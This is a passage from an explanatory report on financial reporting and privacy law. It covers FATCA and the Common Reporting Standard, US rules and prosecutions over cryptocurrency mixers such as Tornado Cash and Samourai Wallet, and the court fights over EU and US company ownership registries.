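1. check its accounts for any that belong to Americans, or to foreign companies with substantial American owners
2. report those accounts every year, with the holder's name, address and taxpayer number, the balance, and usually the money paid in and out
3. withhold 30% from certain payments to customers who won't answer its questions, and to institutions that don't comply
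4. ask the customer for a waiver if local law forbids the report, and close the account if the customer refuses

A person's deposits at one bank are exempt if they total $50,000 or less. Congress has not raised that figure since 2010, although prices have risen by roughly half.

Officials have repeatedly postponed the most ambitious part of the third duty, which would apply to payments that a bank makes abroad out of money it received from the United States. The IRS's *Regulations Reducing Burden Under FATCA and Chapter 3* (2018) proposed another delay. It also proposed ending withholding on the proceeds when a foreign bank sells American shares or bonds, because the tax on other payments was already "a significant incentive" to comply.

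An example with invented figures illustrates how strong the incentive is. Suppose the bank in Ghent earns $500 a year from each of its 40 American customers, or $20,000 in all. Finding and reporting them costs $150,000 a year, so their business alone wouldn't justify the expense. But the bank also earns $8 million a year in interest on $200 million of American bonds. If it ignores FATCA, it loses 30% of that interest, or $2.4 million a year, which is 16 times the cost of complying.

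The bank could close the 40 accounts, but it would still need procedures to make sure it had no American customers. It could sell its bonds, but the tax also applies to income the bank collects for its customers, so a local dentist who owned American shares through the bank would have good reason to move to a competitor.

TIGTA's *Additional Actions Are Needed to Address Non-Filing and Non-Reporting Compliance* (2022), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, found that about 380,000 institutions had registered with the IRS by March 2021, but only a quarter had filed a report on an American account. Many of the others had nothing to report and presumably registered to protect their American income.

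### How the agreements got around privacy law

Many foreign banks could not legally comply because privacy or secrecy laws stopped them from sending customers' details to the IRS. Some also could not lawfully close an account when its owner refused to waive those protections. In February 2012 the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain proposed a solution in their *Joint Statement regarding an Intergovernmental Approach to Improving International Tax Compliance*. Each European government would remove the legal conflict by passing a law that required banks to report American customers to the national tax office, which would then send the data to the IRS.

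In return, the United States would stop withholding from banks in that country and stop making them close the accounts of uncooperative customers. It also promised to send back information about Europeans' accounts at American banks.

That June, Japan and Switzerland negotiated a second type of agreement, under which banks report directly to the IRS, as Clearstream's *U.S.A. FATCA joint implementation statements by U.S. Treasury, Japan and Switzerland* (2012) explains. By June 2020 there were 99 agreements of the first type and 14 of the second.

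The Treasury made these agreements without asking the Senate to approve them as treaties. Foreign legislatures passed the laws that put them into effect, but under pressure, because refusing would have left their own banks facing the 30% tax. Countries pass laws to stay off FATF's lists under similar pressure.

### From Americans to almost everyone who banks abroad

European governments wanted the same information about their own taxpayers. In the 2012 statement, they and the United States also promised to work with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, toward a common model. The OECD published the Common Reporting Standard in 2014. According to GAO's *Foreign Asset Reporting*, the standard drew heavily on the FATCA agreements, and its system for transmitting data was modeled on the American one.

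The new Common Reporting Standard covers far more people than FATCA. FATCA applies to American citizens and residents, while the new standard requires banks to report almost every account held by someone who lives in another country. The bank's government then passes the details to the country where the customer lives. Participating countries chose this expansion, each passing its own legislation. In 2022 the OECD approved a companion framework for crypto-assets, which would otherwise have been an easy way to avoid bank reporting. The first countries told crypto businesses to start collecting the data in January 2026, for exchange in 2027.

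The United States has not joined the Common Reporting Standard, and it sends other countries less account information than it receives from them. Treasury officials told GAO that joining would require Congress to change several laws. American institutions would have to report the balances of foreign residents' accounts, more of their foreign income, the proceeds when they sell investments, and the foreign owners of certain companies. GAO also pointed out that joining would give the IRS no additional information about Americans and would impose new costs on American banks. The United States therefore has little to gain from giving other countries the information it demands from them.

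A country that controls something firms everywhere need can impose duties on firms it has no direct authority over. Those firms may do little business with the people the rule targets, like the bank in Ghent with its 40 American customers, and their own governments may end up enforcing the rule to protect them. Advanced chips are another such input, and some US chip rules already apply to data centers abroad. This power depends on how hard the input is to replace. If Belgium threatened to tax foreign banks' Belgian income in the same way, most of them could sell their Belgian investments.

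### What the reports have produced

Congress's tax forecasters expected FATCA to raise $8.7 billion from 2010 to 2020. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration could trace only about $14 million in assessments to the law, while the IRS had spent $574 million on the program. By the end of fiscal 2024, spending had reached almost $683 million.

The $14 million probably understates the law's effect, because it leaves out people who started declaring foreign income when they learned that their banks would report it. Nobody has measured how many did. Between 2014 and 2022, payers also withheld more than $4 billion from institutions that did not comply. That money came out of payments to foreign institutions, so it is weak evidence of how much tax Americans had been evading.

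The reports are often poor. Banks sent about 34 million for tax years 2016 to 2019, and 56% had no valid taxpayer number, which made it hard for the IRS to match them with tax returns. The IRS had agreed to overlook many missing numbers on older accounts during those years. The threat of a 30% tax persuaded banks to send reports, but the IRS has been reluctant to use the tax against banks that send poor ones.

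Defenders of FATCA argue that offshore evasion is large and that the IRS cannot find it from what taxpayers declare. In 2021 an IRS research official told a Senate subcommittee that, on a preliminary count, Americans had $3.7 trillion in assets abroad in 2017, including $2 trillion in countries known for tax evasion. These figures are better evidence of the opportunity for evasion than of its amount, since an account in such a country can be legal.

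FATCA also requires taxpayers to list their own larger foreign accounts, and comparing those lists with the banks' reports gives better evidence of hidden deposits. For tax year 2018, the IRS picked out 1,205 tax returns that listed nearly $16 billion in foreign accounts, while banks had reported $173 billion for the same taxpayers. Some of the $157 billion gap may come from currency conversion errors and misplaced decimal points in the banks' reports.

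The same problem affects the figures in TIGTA's *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026). The IRS had identified 405 taxpayers who appeared not to have declared foreign accounts worth nearly $6.2 trillion in total. Three of them accounted for almost $6 trillion, an implausible amount, and the auditors excluded them from averages.

IRS staff referred 164 of the 405 taxpayers for possible examination, but the IRS examined only 12. Seven of those examinations changed nothing, and the other five produced $39.7 million in additional tax, nearly three times the total TIGTA had traced in its earlier audit. The IRS sent letters to the remaining 241 taxpayers, and 34 of them filed corrected returns that added about $1.4 million in tax. It did not charge any of the 241 the initial $10,000 penalty for failing to file.

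The results of the five examinations support the defenders, because they suggest the data can uncover a lot of unpaid tax when the IRS follows it up. Officials blamed limited resources for the small number of examinations, and the IRS division responsible then lost 742 revenue agents in fiscal 2025. But the IRS also rejected TIGTA's recommendation to measure the program's results better, saying that Congress requires the reports and that the agency treats them like any other third-party information. Officials said other parts of the agency also used the data, but could not supply figures to support this.

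### Accidental Americans

Suppose Luc, a customer of the bank in Ghent, was born in Chicago while his Belgian parents were studying there, and left as a baby. He is an "accidental American", a person with US citizenship but no real ties to the country. Most countries tax the people who live in them, but the United States also taxes its citizens who live abroad. Before FATCA, Luc might never have heard from the IRS. Now his birthplace gives his bank a reason to ask questions, and he may not have the US taxpayer number it asks for.

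Some banks prefer to avoid American customers. In four of the five countries where GAO held interviews and focus groups, it heard that banks had closed Americans' accounts or refused to open new ones. One person lost business, savings and money market accounts, and had to find a local resident to co-sign for a new one. Smaller institutions seemed more likely to refuse Americans, who brought in too little profit to cover the cost and risk of reporting them. The interviews and focus groups don't show how common refusals are, but they are consistent with the finances of the bank in Ghent, which loses money on its American customers.

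The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an office within the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests, supports an exception for Americans who genuinely live abroad. It thinks this would make banks more willing to serve them without much harm to FATCA's purpose. Under the exception, an ordinary current account in Luc's home town would no longer count as offshore for him.

He could also give up his citizenship. *Thousands renounce US citizenship as expat figures near record high* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the Treasury's published lists of people who gave up citizenship or long-term residency contained 4,574 names in the first nine months of 2026. The average from 2000 to 2008 was below 500 a year. The rise began after Congress passed FATCA, though the lists don't give people's reasons.

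### The lawsuits

American opponents of the law have failed in court so far. Republicans Overseas' *What is FATCA?* argues that the law violates several constitutional rights and keeps Americans abroad from getting everyday financial services. The group backed a lawsuit whose plaintiffs included Senator Rand Paul. They argued, among other things, that the reports were unreasonable searches and that the Treasury had no power to make the agreements by itself. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the dismissal of the case because no plaintiff had standing, and in 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The courts thus left the privacy question undecided, as they had for the depositors in *Shultz*.

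European opponents have had more success with data protection law. A dual Belgian-American citizen and an association of accidental Americans complained to Belgium's data protection authority, which in May 2023 banned the finance ministry from sending accidental Americans' tax data to the IRS. The authority objected that the transfers covered nearly all Belgian-Americans, most of whom posed no risk of tax evasion, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Belgium ordered to stop 'illegal' sharing of 'Accidental Americans' tax data with US again*.

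The ministry appealed, and in December 2023 a Brussels court annulled the decision because the authority had not given adequate reasons. A differently composed panel of the authority reached the same conclusion in April 2025. According to Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers*, the panel found violations of the rules on proportionality, transparency and transfers outside the EU. The panel gave Belgium a year to fix them before a ban took effect. The ministry appealed again, and the court sent 13 questions to the EU Court of Justice in December 2025, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025).

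The case depends heavily on a transitional clause in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which keeps international agreements made before May 24, 2016 in force if they complied with the EU law of the time. Belgium signed its FATCA agreement in 2014. The Brussels court has asked whether such an agreement met the older rules, which already required officials to collect only the data they needed and keep it only as long as necessary. It has also asked who has to prove this, and whether a transitional clause can protect an old agreement indefinitely. Its other questions concern the safeguards that transfers to the United States need today.

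The EU court published the questions in February 2026, according to MLex's *Belgian questions on GDPR compliance over bank data transfers to US* (2026). It does not appear to have answered them by early December. Its answer could affect the agreements of every EU country. If it rules against the transfers, European banks could return to their position before 2012, when their own law forbade the reports and 30% of their American income was at risk.

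## How did the rules reach cryptocurrency and software developers?

AML rules and FATCA both work through a business that handles the customer's money. Cryptocurrency, which began with Bitcoin in 2009, lets people pay each other without such a business. A network of computers keeps a shared public ledger, called a blockchain, and whoever holds the secret key to an address on the ledger can spend the coins recorded there. FinCEN extended its rules fairly easily to the exchanges where people buy and sell these coins. Applying the rules to software that moves coins without anyone holding them for the customer was much harder, and by 2023 the US government had put code on a sanctions list and charged its developers with crimes.

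### Who counts as a money transmitter

A money transmitter accepts money from one person and sends it to another person or place. It must register with FinCEN, run an AML program and file SARs. In 2011 FinCEN extended the definition of money transmission from currency to "other value that substitutes for currency" as well, and that phrase brought cryptocurrency under the rules.

In March 2013, FinCEN issued guidance that divided people who deal in virtual currency into users, exchangers and administrators (FinCEN, 2013). Users have no AML duties, so Dana could accept bitcoin for a wedding without registering. An exchanger swaps virtual currency for ordinary money or other virtual currency as a business (JD Supra, *FinCEN Issues Virtual Currency Guidance*). An administrator issues a virtual currency and can take it out of circulation. FinCEN generally treats exchangers and administrators as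 money transmitters.

FinCEN presented this as an interpretation of existing rules, so it did not have to ask for public comment. Congress later added the phrase about substitute value to the Bank Secrecy Act in its 2020 AML law. Officials had also introduced the original $10,000 cash reports before Congress voted on them.

In May 2019, FinCEN issued longer guidance that covered software. For wallets, it considered who owned the coins and whether the company had "total independent control" over them. A company that supplies a second key to approve payments, but can't spend the coins alone, is not a money transmitter if it does nothing more. A business that accepts coins and sends them on in a way that hides their source is a money transmitter, but someone who only supplies anonymizing software is not.

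### Names that travel with the money

Since 1996, the travel rule has required American financial institutions to pass on the sender's name, address and account number with most transfers of $3,000 or more. The 2019 guidance confirmed that the rule applies to exchanges. A month later, FATF asked all countries to adopt a similar rule with a threshold of $1,000. The European Union's version has applied to transfers of any size between crypto companies since the end of 2024.

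A blockchain payment has no field for a name, so exchanges had to build separate systems to send one another their customers' details. The rule is also designed for transfers with a company at each end. If Dana sends coins from an exchange to a wallet on her own phone, there is no second company to receive her details.

In December 2020, FinCEN proposed that banks and exchanges report transfers above $10,000 to or from private wallets, and record the other party's name and address for those above $3,000. In October 2023, it proposed using section 311, the power it had used against ABLV, to require reports on transactions involving mixing, which means combining many people's coins to hide who paid whom. Its definition of mixing included using an address only once, which many ordinary wallets do automatically as a precaution.

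FinCEN withdrew both proposals on October 5, 2026, citing the public comments and the administration's "deregulatory agenda" (FinCEN, 2026). The withdrawal is good evidence that the regime does not always expand, though a later administration could propose the same rules again.

An identity check at an exchange can reveal more than one at a bank. A bank knows only about its own accounts, but anyone who learns which address is Dana's can look up every payment it has made or received. Under the third-party doctrine, investigators can usually get her name from the exchange without a warrant.

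### How a mixer works

That openness gives honest people a reason to use mixers. Without one, a supplier whom Dana paid in cryptocurrency could see how much money she had at the address she paid from and whom else she paid. Thieves use mixers because investigators can follow stolen coins on the same ledger.

Tornado Cash, which three developers launched in 2019, runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain whose coin is called ether. If Dana wanted to use it, she would do the following:

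1. She deposits a standard amount, such as one ether, in a shared pool, together with a scrambled version of a secret number that only she knows.
2. She waits while other people deposit the same amount.
3. From a new address, she submits a mathematical proof that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits. The proof does not reveal which one.
4. The pool sends one ether to the new address and marks the secret as used, so that she can't withdraw twice.

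Anyone can see every deposit and withdrawal, but the pool's records don't show which withdrawal matches which deposit. Each user becomes harder to trace as more people use the pool.

Older mixers had an operator who took customers' coins and paid out different ones. The operator could have asked for a passport, refused a thief or filed a report. Prosecutors treated the man who ran Bitcoin Fog, one such mixer, as an unlicensed money transmitter and a launderer. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld his conviction in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

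The Tornado Cash pools are smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain. In May 2020 the developers gave up the ability to change or delete the main pools. After that, nobody could add an identity check to those pools or turn away a deposit, and the pools would keep working even if the developers disappeared. But the developers still ran a website that made the pools easy to use, and they kept a share of the tokens that gave holders a vote on some other parts of the system.

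### Sanctions on code that nobody controls

In March 2022, hackers stole about $620 million from Ronin, a network used by players of an online game. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking unit already under US sanctions. The developers of Tornado Cash, a service that pools users' coins to hide where they came from, then changed their website to block addresses on the sanctions list, but the hackers could still use the pools directly or move the coins to a new address first.

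On August 8, 2022, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs sanctions, sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to deal with it. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) explains that the listing covered the website's address and certain wallet addresses. Many of those wallet addresses belonged to the pools. OFAC said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash, including $455 million that the Lazarus Group had stolen. The $7 billion was close to the total of all deposits, including legitimate ones. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, linked at least $1.5 billion to crime. That is still a large sum, and tracing can miss unreported crimes.

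The sanctions affected people who had done nothing wrong. Someone used Tornado Cash to send small amounts of ether to celebrities, who could not refuse them and so technically received money from a sanctioned source. OFAC said it would not prioritize such cases. It also said Americans could still copy, discuss and publish the code.

Six users sued, with money from the exchange Coinbase. One of them had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers. They lost in the trial court, but in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit (2024) ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind the sanctions, lets a president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The court reasoned as follows:

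1. Judges must decide for themselves what "property" means. The trial court had been wrong to defer to OFAC's definition, because the Supreme Court had ended that kind of deference in June 2024.
2. In ordinary usage, property is something that a person can own, and an owner can normally keep other people from using it.
3. Nobody can own the unchangeable pools in that sense. More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in the procedure that removed anyone's power to alter them, and even the sanctions had not stopped North Korean hackers from using them.
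4. OFAC's own definition of property includes contracts and services. But a smart contract of this kind has no second party who agrees to anything, and the code is a tool that people may use in providing a service, not a service in itself.
5. The pools were therefore not property, and OFAC had no power to block them.

The third step is the most important and the easiest to attack. It makes the pools immune from sanctions because their developers arranged for nobody to be in charge, so anyone who wants to protect a laundering tool could do the same. The judges called OFAC's worries about foreign launderers "undeniably legitimate" and suggested that Congress might update the law, but they thought that closing the gap was a job for legislators.

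This ruling limited the regime more than the border-report cases did, because the court rejected this use of the law, not just the procedure. But the court was interpreting a statute, so Congress could reverse the ruling. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the reasoning may not apply to code that a group still controls.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, and argued that this ended the lawsuit. The trial judge disagreed because the Treasury could have listed it again. In April he declared the listing unlawful and permanently barred OFAC from enforcing it. The Treasury kept sanctions on one of the founders, Roman Semenov.

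### The trial of Roman Storm

*Van Loon* did little to help the founders in criminal court. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* said the ruling left the Justice Department's power to prosecute "largely untouched". A Dutch court had already convicted another founder, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed.

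Federal agents arrested the third founder, Roman Storm, in Washington State in August 2023. Prosecutors in New York charged him with conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Storm argued that he could not have transmitted anyone's money because he never held it. FinCEN's guidance seemed to support him, but in September 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case. She held that the criminal statute, which covers "transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means", does not require control over the funds.

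This left American law with two tests. A developer who never controls customers' coins may have no duty under FinCEN's guidance to register or check anyone's identity, but may still be running a money transmitting business under Judge Failla's reading of the criminal law.

At trial the government presented evidence that the founders did more than write code. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, they paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million. Prosecutors said Storm knew of numerous cases in which criminals had moved stolen coins through Tornado Cash, more than $1 billion in all, and that he kept the service going after the FBI had publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for the Ronin theft. The defense answered that he could not have stopped the hackers from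 using the pools, which was true, but he could have stopped them from using the website.

On August 6, 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted Storm of the money transmitting conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison. It deadlocked on the money laundering and sanctions charges, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring* (2025). Prosecutors did not mention the deadlock in their announcement. Storm asked Judge Failla that September to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided charges.

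Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) took Storm's conviction as a warning to developers to find out whether they need a license. That is sensible advice, but a license would probably not have prevented his conviction. Before the trial, prosecutors dropped the part of the charge about his failure to register with FinCEN. The remaining part relied on a Patriot Act clause that makes it a crime for any business, licensed or not, to transmit money it knows came from crime.

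### Samourai Wallet

The same New York office brought a similar case over Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin app by Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill. Users kept their own keys, so Samourai could not spend their coins. But it ran a server for its mixing service, Whirlpool, that arranged groups of users to swap coins in batches. A second feature, Ricochet, added extra steps between sender and recipient to make a payment harder to trace.

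In August 2023, six months before the indictment, prosecutors asked FinCEN officials about the Samourai app. The officials said the fact that Samourai did not take custody of the coins would "strongly suggest" it was not a money transmitter, according to a letter to the judge from the defense law firm, Dechert (2025). Prosecutors did not disclose the conversation until April 2025. Bitcoin Magazine's *SDNY Withholding Of Evidence Undermines Charges Against Samourai Wallet*, which openly sides with the developers, accused prosecutors of suppressing evidence. Prosecutors answered that the officials' comments were informal opinions of individual employees. FinCEN had not issued a formal ruling, but the officials were applying its published guidance in a fairly obvious way.

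The two men pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to operate a money transmitting business that they knew was moving criminal proceeds. In return, prosecutors dropped a laundering charge with a 20-year maximum. In November Judge Denise Cote sentenced Rodriguez to five years, the most the law allowed, and Hill to four. Because they pleaded guilty, no appeals court has decided whether someone who never holds the coins can be a money transmitter.

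The evidence of intent was strong. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) quotes Rodriguez describing mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin". Hill recommended Whirlpool on a criminal forum to someone who wanted to "clean dirty BTC". Rodriguez publicly encouraged people who had hacked a social media platform to send the proceeds through it.

More than $2 billion passed through the two services, and the government traced about $237 million of it, or at most 12%, to crime. The criminal total could be higher, because the services existed to defeat tracing, but much of the remaining money may have belonged to people who only wanted privacy.

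### A change of policy, and bills to make it last

While both cases were under way, the Justice Department said it would mostly stop bringing similar cases. In April 2025 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors not to target exchanges, mixers or private wallets for what their users did, or for breaking regulations unknowingly. In August, two weeks after the Storm verdict, another senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said merely writing code "without ill intent" was not a crime. He added that the department would not bring new charges under the Patriot Act clause against developers of truly decentralized software who had no custody or control of users' assets.

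The department still pursued Storm and the Samourai founders, on the grounds that they knew whose money they were moving. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Mixer Co-Founder Gets Four Years in Money-Laundering Case* (2025) called the Samourai case one of the "rare" cryptocurrency prosecutions under the Trump administration. Developers can't rely on this policy for long, because a later attorney general could withdraw it with another memo.

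Only a statute would bind later prosecutors. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would provide that developers who can't control users' coins are not money transmitters. The House included a version in the CLARITY Act, a broad bill on crypto markets that it passed in July 2025. Senators Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a separate version in January 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat objected that such a clause would make unlicensed money transmission harder to prosecute.

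Their objection is strongest for a service like Samourai, where the developers never held the coins but ran the server and invited criminals to use it. A clause based only on control of the coins could protect those developers as well as a student who posts code online. Lawmakers could instead protect people who publish or maintain software but not those who run a service, though they would have to decide whether operating a website like Tornado Cash's counts as publishing software or running a service.

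### Stablecoins and anonymous accounts

Legislatures have meanwhile voted to extend identity checks to companies that do have control. The GENIUS Act of July 2025 made American stablecoin issuers financial institutions under the Bank Secrecy Act and required them to have the technical ability to freeze or block tokens when legally obliged to. In June 2026, regulators proposed an identity rule for issuers that would implement part of the act.

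An identity program covers only people who open an account with the issuer. After Dana buys $500 in stablecoins, she can send them to a supplier's private wallet, and the supplier can send them on, without the issuer learning the recipients' names. Stablecoins circulate much like banknotes, except that they leave a public trail and the issuer can freeze them remotely. If regulators later want names for every holder, they will face the same problem that defeated FinCEN's private-wallet proposal.

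The European Union goes further. From July 10, 2027, crypto companies there may not offer anonymous accounts or handle coins designed to hide their users' transactions, such as Monero. People can still own Monero and keep it in a private wallet. The regulation's preamble exempts makers of wallet hardware and software who have no access to the coins.

### Did the function stay the same?

Defenders of these rules think they simply apply to money transmission done with a new technology, while critics think the rules have been extended from intermediaries to people who write software tools.

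The defenders are right about exchanges and stablecoin issuers. An exchange holds customers' money and pays it out on request, much as a bank does, and exempting it would have given launderers an easy way around the banks. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Issues Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance and Advisory* traces even the rule on mixers to a precedent outside cryptocurrency, a 2007 FinCEN ruling on a company that helped people shop online anonymously. Congress has since voted for this expansion twice, in 2020 and 2025.

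The critics have the better case on the Tornado Cash sanctions. OFAC used a 1977 law about foreigners' property to ban every American from using programs that no one owned. This was a fairly clear example of putting an old law to a new use without a vote in Congress, and a court stopped it.

The prosecutions are harder to classify. Congress voted for the Patriot Act clause eight years before Bitcoin existed, so it can't have considered whether the clause covered people who never touch the money. FinCEN's staff doubted that Samourai was a money transmitter. Both facts suggest that prosecutors extended the law. But these defendants all did more than write code. They ran a website or a server, earned money from the service, and, according to the government's evidence, knew that criminals were using it.

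A programmer who publishes a mixer and then leaves it alone therefore faces less legal risk than readers of the headlines about Storm might think. The risk grows if she also runs the mixer's website, earns money from its use, and keeps going after reading that stolen coins are passing through it.

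## What happened when company ownership registries met privacy objections?

Because people hide money behind companies, the European Union and the United States both required companies to report their beneficial owners to central registries. Both later scaled back these rules. The EU's highest court ended general public access to the registries in 2022, and the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report in 2025. The US cut back much further, because EU companies must still report their owners, and officials can still look them up.

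### What a shell company hides

A shell company has little or no business of its own and exists mainly to hold assets or pass on money. Suppose a minister wants to buy a villa with a bribe. He has a lawyer set up a company, which belongs to a second company in another country, which belongs to a trust in a third. The land registry names only the first company. An investigator trying to identify the minister may have to send a legal request to each country in turn, and any of them may be slow to answer. With an accurate registry of beneficial owners, she could find him in one search.

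In 2016 the Panama Papers exposed about 214,000 offshore entities and linked more than 140 politicians and officials to them. A World Bank study found that 70% of grand corruption cases involved anonymously owned companies, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). That figure gives investigators a good reason to want owners' names, but it doesn't measure what share of anonymous companies are corrupt. Some owners only want to keep a purchase secret from competitors or avoid a stalker.

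A public register also helps people who have no power to demand records. In 2018 the Czech branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, looked into a large farming business that Prime Minister Andrej Babiš had placed in trusts. The group found him listed as a beneficial owner in Slovakia's register.

### Europe opens the registers, and a court closes them

A 2015 EU directive required member countries to pass laws setting up company ownership registers. Officials and banks could search them, but anyone else had to show a "legitimate interest", which the directive did not define. Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* explains that many journalists and campaigners could not get access, or found the procedures too restrictive to be useful. Registrars struggled to decide who counted as a journalist.

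In 2018 the EU dropped the test and opened the registers to everyone. Lawmakers wrote in the law's preamble that press scrutiny would help investigators and that damage to owners' reputations would discourage the misuse of companies. The European Parliament and the member governments both approved the expansion.

Luxembourg's register then refused two requests to hide owners' details from the public, and both disputes reached the EU Court of Justice, which decided them together in *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022). WM, who owned a real-estate company, said that he often traveled to unstable countries and that publicity could get him kidnapped or killed. The other request came from a company called Sovim. The Court struck down general public access on November 22, 2022, reasoning as follows:

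1. Showing the public who owns a company interferes with the owner's rights to private life and data protection, even if nobody misuses the information.
2. The interference is serious. An unlimited number of people can learn about someone's investments, copy the details and pass them on, and the owner can hardly stop them.
3. Preventing money laundering and terrorist financing can justify even a serious interference. Openness for its own sake can't, because the EU's principle of transparency applies to public institutions and not to private owners.
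4. Public access can help prevent laundering.
5. It is not strictly necessary, however. The European Commission, which had proposed the law, said that "legitimate interest" was too hard to define, but that difficulty doesn't justify admitting everyone. Journalists and civil society groups that work on laundering have such an interest, and so do people about to do business with a company.
6. Public access also fails to strike a fair balance. Fighting laundering is mainly a job for the authorities and obliged businesses such as banks, which already had access. Opening the registers to everyone else added too little benefit to make up for the much greater intrusion, and the directive's safeguards were too weak.

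The Court's view of what was necessary is the easiest part of its ruling to criticize, because it sent countries back to the "legitimate interest" test, which had already failed once. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, says that this test usually ends up restricting access. He gives the example of Argentina, where journalists and legislators investigating a former vice president had to go to court because the commercial registry decided they had no legitimate interest. But governments could define the test better and pay enough staff to apply it, and a privacy right would protect very little if officials could ignore it whenever it was inconvenient.

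WM won without having to prove he was in danger. The 2018 directive already let countries hide an owner's details in exceptional cases, such as when the owner faced a disproportionate risk of kidnapping or extortion. The Court could have told Luxembourg to apply that exemption generously, but it ruled in favor of every owner. Transparency International EU thinks the fear of kidnapping is overstated, because the registers don't show anyone's net worth and owners can usually give a work address. That argument is reasonable for most owners, but not for someone whose link to a particular company would be enough to attract a kidnapper.

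Mishcon de Reya, the law firm behind some of the appeals, called the judgment "a victory for data protection" in *European Court of Justice strikes down public registers of beneficial ownership* (2022). Luxembourg, Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Malta began blocking access almost immediately, according to Vistra's *ECJ ruling on access to beneficial ownership information*. In all, at least eight countries blocked access. Another 14 formally kept their registers public, but users often had to identify themselves, pay a fee or download records one at a time.

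Journalists lost the ability to browse company ownership records as well as to look up a company they already suspected. Estonia's register, which is still open, shows why browsing is useful. Teige (2026) points out in *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* that searching for a person there can reveal that two apparently unrelated businesses have the same owner. Under the new EU rules, owners could learn that a journalist had checked their records, though not which journalist.

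### Access by application

The EU's 2024 AML package brought back the legitimate-interest test with more detail. The new directive presumes a legitimate interest for journalists, civil society groups and academics who work on money laundering, and for people who may do business with the company. Registrars must decide on access requests within a fixed number of working days, and other member countries must recognize their approval. Journalists will not have to justify each search separately, according to Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*.

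Governments have been slow to put this into effect. The detailed access rules were due by July 10, 2026, and on September 25 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 18 of the 27 member countries. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked what the 18 had done by late November. Only Austria had brought new access rules into force since the warnings, and its registrar must decide on requests within 12 working days. Greece had passed a law but had not yet started taking applications. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, and Abbott Pugh found no new steps in 11 countries. Some of the 18, including France and Luxembourg, already offered a form of legitimate-interest access, so a warning does not mean a register is closed to everyone.

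The Court has also extended its reasoning beyond ownership registries to older kinds of company record. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), its press release on a case from Latvia, says that countries may not publish details of all a public company's shareholders online unless viewers must meet a condition such as having a legitimate interest. Seventeen minority shareholders brought the complaint. Knobel objects that Latvia and other countries had published such information for decades without evidence of misuse. The Court held that it did not matter whether anyone had suffered.

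### Thirty-two million American companies

In January 2021, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act as part of the AML law that also ordered a review of the cash-reporting threshold. The Act created a registry of company owners that the public could not search. Federal investigators could request records from FinCEN. State and local police could too, but only with a court's permission, and banks needed the customer's consent. On paper, FinCEN had to guard these records more closely than SARs, which hundreds of agencies can search.

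The work fell mostly on small firms, because the Act generally exempted companies with more than 20 full-time American employees and more than $5 million in annual sales. Dana's catering company would have had to send FinCEN her name, date of birth, home address and a copy of an identity document such as her driver's license. If she moved, it would have had 30 days to update the report. FinCEN expected about 32.6 million companies to file in the first year, and estimated that filing would cost about $85 for a company with a simple ownership structure. That was a small sum for most of them, but owners who willfully failed to report risked daily fines and up to two years in prison.

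The National Small Business Association, which represented about 65,000 firms in the case, sued in Alabama and called the Act an overbroad dragnet. In 2024 a trial judge ruled that Congress could not regulate the "non-commercial" act of incorporating a company, according to TSCPA's *Court Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*. More lawsuits followed, and by that winter it was hard for an owner to know whether she had to file:

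| Date | What happened | Did most existing companies have to file? |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2024 | The Alabama judge ruled for the association's members | Yes, by January 1, 2025 |
| December 3, 2024 | A Texas judge blocked the Act nationwide | No |
| December 23, 2024 | Appeals judges suspended the block | Yes |
| December 26, 2024 | Other judges of the same appeals court restored it | No |
| January 7, 2025 | A second Texas judge suspended FinCEN's rule nationwide | No |
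| January 23, 2025 | The Supreme Court paused the first block | No, because of the second |
| February 18, 2025 | The second judge paused his own order | Yes, by March 21 |
| March 2, 2025 | The Treasury said it would not enforce the rule against American companies | Not in practice |

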